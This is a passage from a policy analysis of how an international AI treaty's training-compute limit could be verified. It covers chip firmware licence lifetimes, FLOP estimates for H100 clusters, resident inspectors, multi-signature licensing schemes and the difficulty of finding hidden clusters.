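| Announce withdrawal from the treaty | 12 months before leaving |

The 90-day register would be a poor substitute for a timer. If a state removed chips just after an update, about 320 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP before the next one. The treaty therefore depends on cameras and inspectors to detect the removal at once.

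The complaint procedure would also be too slow for large sites. It allows five days for an explanation and one for access, a total of six days even if the council approves the inspection immediately. In that time, 100,000 H100s could perform 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 times the limit. Even if a rival complained on the day a run began, the procedure could expose the run before it reached the limit only if the cluster had fewer than about 4,800 H100s.

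The other proposals are less specific about timing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and have chips "periodically" check in for a new licence, but its section on licensing gives no interval. The description of firmware licences in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows for either a fixed amount of computation or a fixed time, but gives no value for either. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals without giving a reporting or renewal time for any of them. Four of the eight set a ceiling on training compute, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷.

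### The licence lifetime that follows from a limit

A regulator can calculate the missing number from the limit and the size of the cluster. The table uses a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which Scher and colleagues place among the very largest data centres. The last column shows when the cluster would reach a tenth of the limit, in case the regulator wants a margin for locks that fail or chips that run faster than expected.

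| Training limit | Time to reach it | Time to reach a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues assume that a cheater would use faster, less precise arithmetic and reach 50% of the chip's peak speed. On that assumption, the cluster would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.8 hours instead of seven.

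The draft treaty's limit is far below the size of training runs that last weeks or months, so this cluster could exceed it well before a monthly renewal was due. It would need 145 days to train a model like Grok 4 but would pass the treaty's limit in less than a day.

Whether the resulting licences would be practical for honest sites depends on the limit governments choose. Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP and the regulator wants to stop a violator at a tenth of that, which it would reach on day 29. With one day for reports and four for review, a licence could last 24 days. Weekly renewal would leave a grace period of 17 days. That is much longer than most outages at Facebook, where 90% of network nodes had an average recovery time of 71 hours or less.

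A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would be much harder to enforce, because a cluster could reach it in less time than a four-day review would take. With hourly reports and automatic decisions within six hours, a licence could last about 62 hours and still expire just before the cluster reached the limit. If chips renewed their licences every six hours, they would have a 56-hour grace period. That would cover more than half of outages but fewer than 90%, so a site with five outages a year would lock an average of 0.5 to 2.5 times a year.

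Under the draft treaty's limit, a licence would have to last less than seven hours, even if the regulator caught a violation immediately. More than half of outages could then lock a site without a backup connection. Honest operators couldn't accept this, so large sites would need another way to renew licences or prove what their chips were doing.

### Inspectors as a backup for the network

The most direct solution is to station inspectors at each site, where they can watch the screens, read the power meters and check the cables when the connection is lost. Inspectors from elsewhere would arrive too late. The draft treaty suggests that they should be able to reach a cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, but 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours.

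Permanent monitoring has precedents. According to Scher and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and the IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide. But keeping one inspector from each rival state on duty day and night would take about ten people per site, allowing for shifts and holidays. At 300 sites, that would be 3,000 inspectors, more than ten times as many as the IAEA had in 2021. Having inspectors work normal hours and stay on call for outages would take far fewer people.

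The inspectors could also renew licences without contacting anyone outside, using a signing device at each site that worked only when inspectors from both sides approved. To limit the damage if the host government seized the device, its authority could expire after a day unless the treaty body renewed it over a satellite phone or by courier. If no licence outlasted that authority, a government that seized the device just after a renewal could perform up to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 100,000 H100s. This would exceed the treaty's limit, but the other states would know within hours that something was wrong.

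If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, they can ask the operator to switch them off. A shutdown is much easier to check than the purpose of a computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and suggests checking for a shutdown through a site's power use or thermal images. An honest operator would lose revenue but could restart as soon as the connection returned.

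### Slower links between groups of chips

The same source describes a way to make longer licences safer, similar to RAND's "fixed set". The operator would arrange its chips in groups of, for example, 128, with links between groups that were fast enough to carry the text of questions and answers but too slow for training. A group of 128 H100s would need 226 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and could perform only 1.3 × 10²³ during a 30-day licence, so honest sites could have a grace period of weeks.

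As with the fixed set, the weak point is training spread across many groups. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites Google DeepMind research that achieved similar results with about a hundredth of the usual communication between chips. If that method worked across thousands of groups, a regulator would have to go back to counting all the chips at a site together, and the seven-hour deadline would apply again.

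Slow links also hinder secret cheating more than they hinder an open breach. A government could expel the inspectors, install faster cables and use whatever time remained on its licences. With nearly 30 days left, 100,000 H100s could perform almost 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 times the treaty's limit. The other states would have clear warning, and the draft treaty provides for them to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on the chips.

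### Who signs a rival's licences?

A domestic regulator can sign every licence itself, but rival states wouldn't trust each other to sign licences for their own chips, because either could cheat by continuing to renew them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions that the other party to an agreement could sign instead. That would make cheating harder, but would also let each government shut down its rival's data centres by not renewing the licences.

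Requiring several signatures, as Petrie suggests, doesn't solve this problem if the two rival states are the only signers. Each state can license itself if one signature is enough, and each can cut off the other if both are required. A compromise needs signers other than the two rivals.

| Signatures needed | Can a state license its own chips against its rival's wishes? | Can a rival cut it off? |
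|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | Yes | No |
| 2 of 2 | No | Yes |
| 2 of 3, with one neutral signer | Only if the neutral signer agrees | Only if the neutral signer also refuses |
| 3 of 5, with three neutral signers | Only if two neutral signers agree | Only if two neutral signers also refuse |

Three neutral signers would be harder to bribe or pressure than one, and the scheme could continue if one went offline. But both rivals would have to accept the same three as neutral, and many countries depend on one of the rivals for trade or defence.

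What happens to chips when the council doesn't act matters as much as the number of signatures. The draft treaty's council would start with only the United States and China as members, and both would have to agree before it could act. If each renewal needed the council's approval, either country could stop the other's chips by voting no, whereas if deactivation needed approval, either could protect its own chips the same way. Inspections of suspected sites would also need consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

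Scher and colleagues discuss stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The US and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would permanently disable the chips. Alternatively, new chips could require regular approval from several countries, which could withhold it if a state left the treaty. Unlike permanently disabled chips, these could run again if the dispute ended.

Licence expiry would also help enforce the rules for leaving the agreement. A state that gave its 12 months' notice would have to remove its large clusters or make them permanently unusable before it left. If it kept them instead, the other states could stop renewing their licences, and the chips would lock within one licence lifetime.

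A government that feared being cut off would try to weaken this control. It could insist on long licences or ask for a reserve of licences, arguing that a diplomatic dispute shouldn't shut down its hospitals and banks. A 90-day reserve for 100,000 H100s would allow 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over 300 times the draft treaty's limit. Even if the reserve licences limited the chips to 1% of full speed, they would allow three times the treaty's limit.

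A smaller reserve could be safe. About 300 H100s could run at full speed for 90 days without reaching 10²⁴ FLOP. That many chips might be enough for some essential services, but not for a national AI industry. Another compromise is to keep a larger reserve on site under seals that send an alarm when broken. The IAEA already has more than 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment and material. The alarm would warn the other states on the first day, but the chips could still run for as long as the reserve lasted.

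Mutual dependence might also discourage governments from abusing their power to withhold signatures. If the United States stopped signing for Chinese chips, China could stop signing for American ones. This threat would be weaker against a side that had far fewer chips to lose, or that expected to lose them anyway in a war.

### Chips with no timer

These calculations apply only to chips with a working timer. Scher and colleagues point out that an owner of older chips could refuse the firmware update that adds one. A state could also install the update and then break it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates firmware licences on current chips as very unlikely to withstand attack by a state, though cameras and other ways of detecting tampering might make up for this at sites that inspectors can visit.

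Scher and colleagues expect that mechanisms strong enough for this purpose need another two to five years of development. They think adding the mechanisms to existing chips could then take one or two years, if the treaty body already knew where the chips were.

Many chips would be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, but around a million would still be unaccounted for. If 1% of those were as fast as H100s and in one secret cluster, the cluster could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three days.

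Satellites can help find large sites but not small ones. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. The table combines their assessment with the usual training speed.

| Hidden cluster | How easy it is to find | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
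|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | Fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling | 289 days | 790 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Usually visible to satellites, unless the owner hides it | 2.9 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 H100s | Difficult to hide, but not impossible | 7 hours | 289 days |

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore requires inspectors to find clusters in buildings that look ordinary from above. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors could concentrate on the largest sites, but governments would have to accept much more capable models. Informants could help in either case, and the draft treaty would offer them protection and asylum.

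New chips made without timers could also escape the scheme. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is manageable for now, because very few factories can make advanced AI chips and nobody could build another in secret. The draft treaty would require tracking every new chip from the factory to a declared site, and halting production wherever that was impossible. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis. If better algorithms made those adequate for dangerous training, a regulator would have to put timers in home computers or accept that the limit no longer covered every machine that could be used to break it.
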